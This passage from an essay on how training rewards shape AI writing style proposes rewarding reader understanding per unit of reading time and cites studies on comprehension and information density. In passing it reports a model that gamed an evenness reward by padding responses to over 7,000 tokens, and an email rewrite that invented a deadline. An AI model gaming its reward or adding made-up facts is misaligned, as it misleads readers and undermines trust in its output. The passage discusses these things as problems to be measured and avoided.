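Human feedback could also have encouraged some of these features. "Where this asymmetry bites" is livelier than "where this asymmetry causes a problem", and raters may have liked it. Training for brevity may not explain why linked words are put far apart, since that doesn't obviously save tokens.

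Training could also make a text both longer and denser. Suppose human feedback leads a model to make ten points instead of five, while another reward cuts each point from 20 words to 15. The text grows from 100 words to 150, but each sentence is denser. A strict word limit might then make the sentences denser still, unless the model drops some points.

Researchers could test this more directly by training one copy of an open model with a length penalty and another without, having both rewrite the same texts, and timing people as they read the rewrites and answer questions about them.

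### Rewarding understanding instead of brevity

Developers could reward a text for how much readers understand in the time they spend on it. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, collected the measurements this would need. Thirty undergraduates answered questions about scientific findings, read a news article, research paper abstract or social media post about each finding, and then answered the same questions again.

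The table shows the average improvement in their scores, out of 100, and two ways of taking reading time into account.

| Format | Points gained | Reading time | Points per minute | Points gained, minus 10 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 58.6 | 168 s | 20.9 | 30.5 |
| Abstract | 54.0 | 92 s | 35.1 | 38.6 |
| Social media post | 26.7 | 36 s | 44.4 | 20.7 |

A reward based on points per minute would favour the social media posts, although their readers got about half the questions wrong. Subtracting a penalty for reading time avoids this. With the arbitrary penalty of 10 points per minute, the abstract scores highest. Below about 3.6 points per minute, the news article does. A lower penalty might suit a patient reading about their own scan, and a higher one might suit a manager with 50 emails to answer. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*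 (2026) similarly describes readers as trying to understand as much as possible while limiting time, memory use and rereading.

Soós and colleagues also chose training examples based on understanding. They had a language model simulate readers answering questions before and after reading each article, and kept only the articles from which these simulated readers learned something. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on those articles.

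People who read the trained model's articles answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for articles from the strongest competing system. The raw gain from before to after reading did not differ significantly between the two, but the gain adjusted for what people already knew was higher for the trained model (0.78 versus 0.72). The systems also differed in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of choosing articles by what readers learned. That selection method did not take reading time into account.

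Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to make text easier to process but did not measure whether readers understood it. When they rewarded a Mistral model only for spreading information evenly over the whole response, its average response grew from 1,500 tokens to 7,221. Long nonsense can score well on evenness, so a poorly chosen readability target can produce padding.

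The revised reward allows information density to vary over a response but discourages sudden jumps. A Llama model trained this way did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained with an existing method. It favoured "that" in 78% of cases where the word would smooth the flow of information, compared with 73% before this training and 77% with the existing method. The model's own probabilities determined which cases counted, and no readers took part.

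No one seems to have trained a model directly on how much readers understand per minute. For Daniel's email, developers could ask readers when he wants to meet, what the draft lacks and when Priya will send her figures. They would grade the answers against his original note, which gives no date for the figures, so a version with the invented Wednesday deadline would lose marks.

Testing every rewrite on people would be too slow for training, so developers would need simulated readers. An ordinary language model is a poor substitute because it can take in a whole text at once and may easily process wording that slows people down. When Soós and colleagues had a model answer their questions directly, it got 91.6% right, compared with 35.2% for people across all the tests. Making it answer from a short, imperfect memory of the text and letting it express uncertainty lowered its score to 39.1%.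 Even then, it only weakly predicted which topics people would learn most about, and it did not estimate their reading time.
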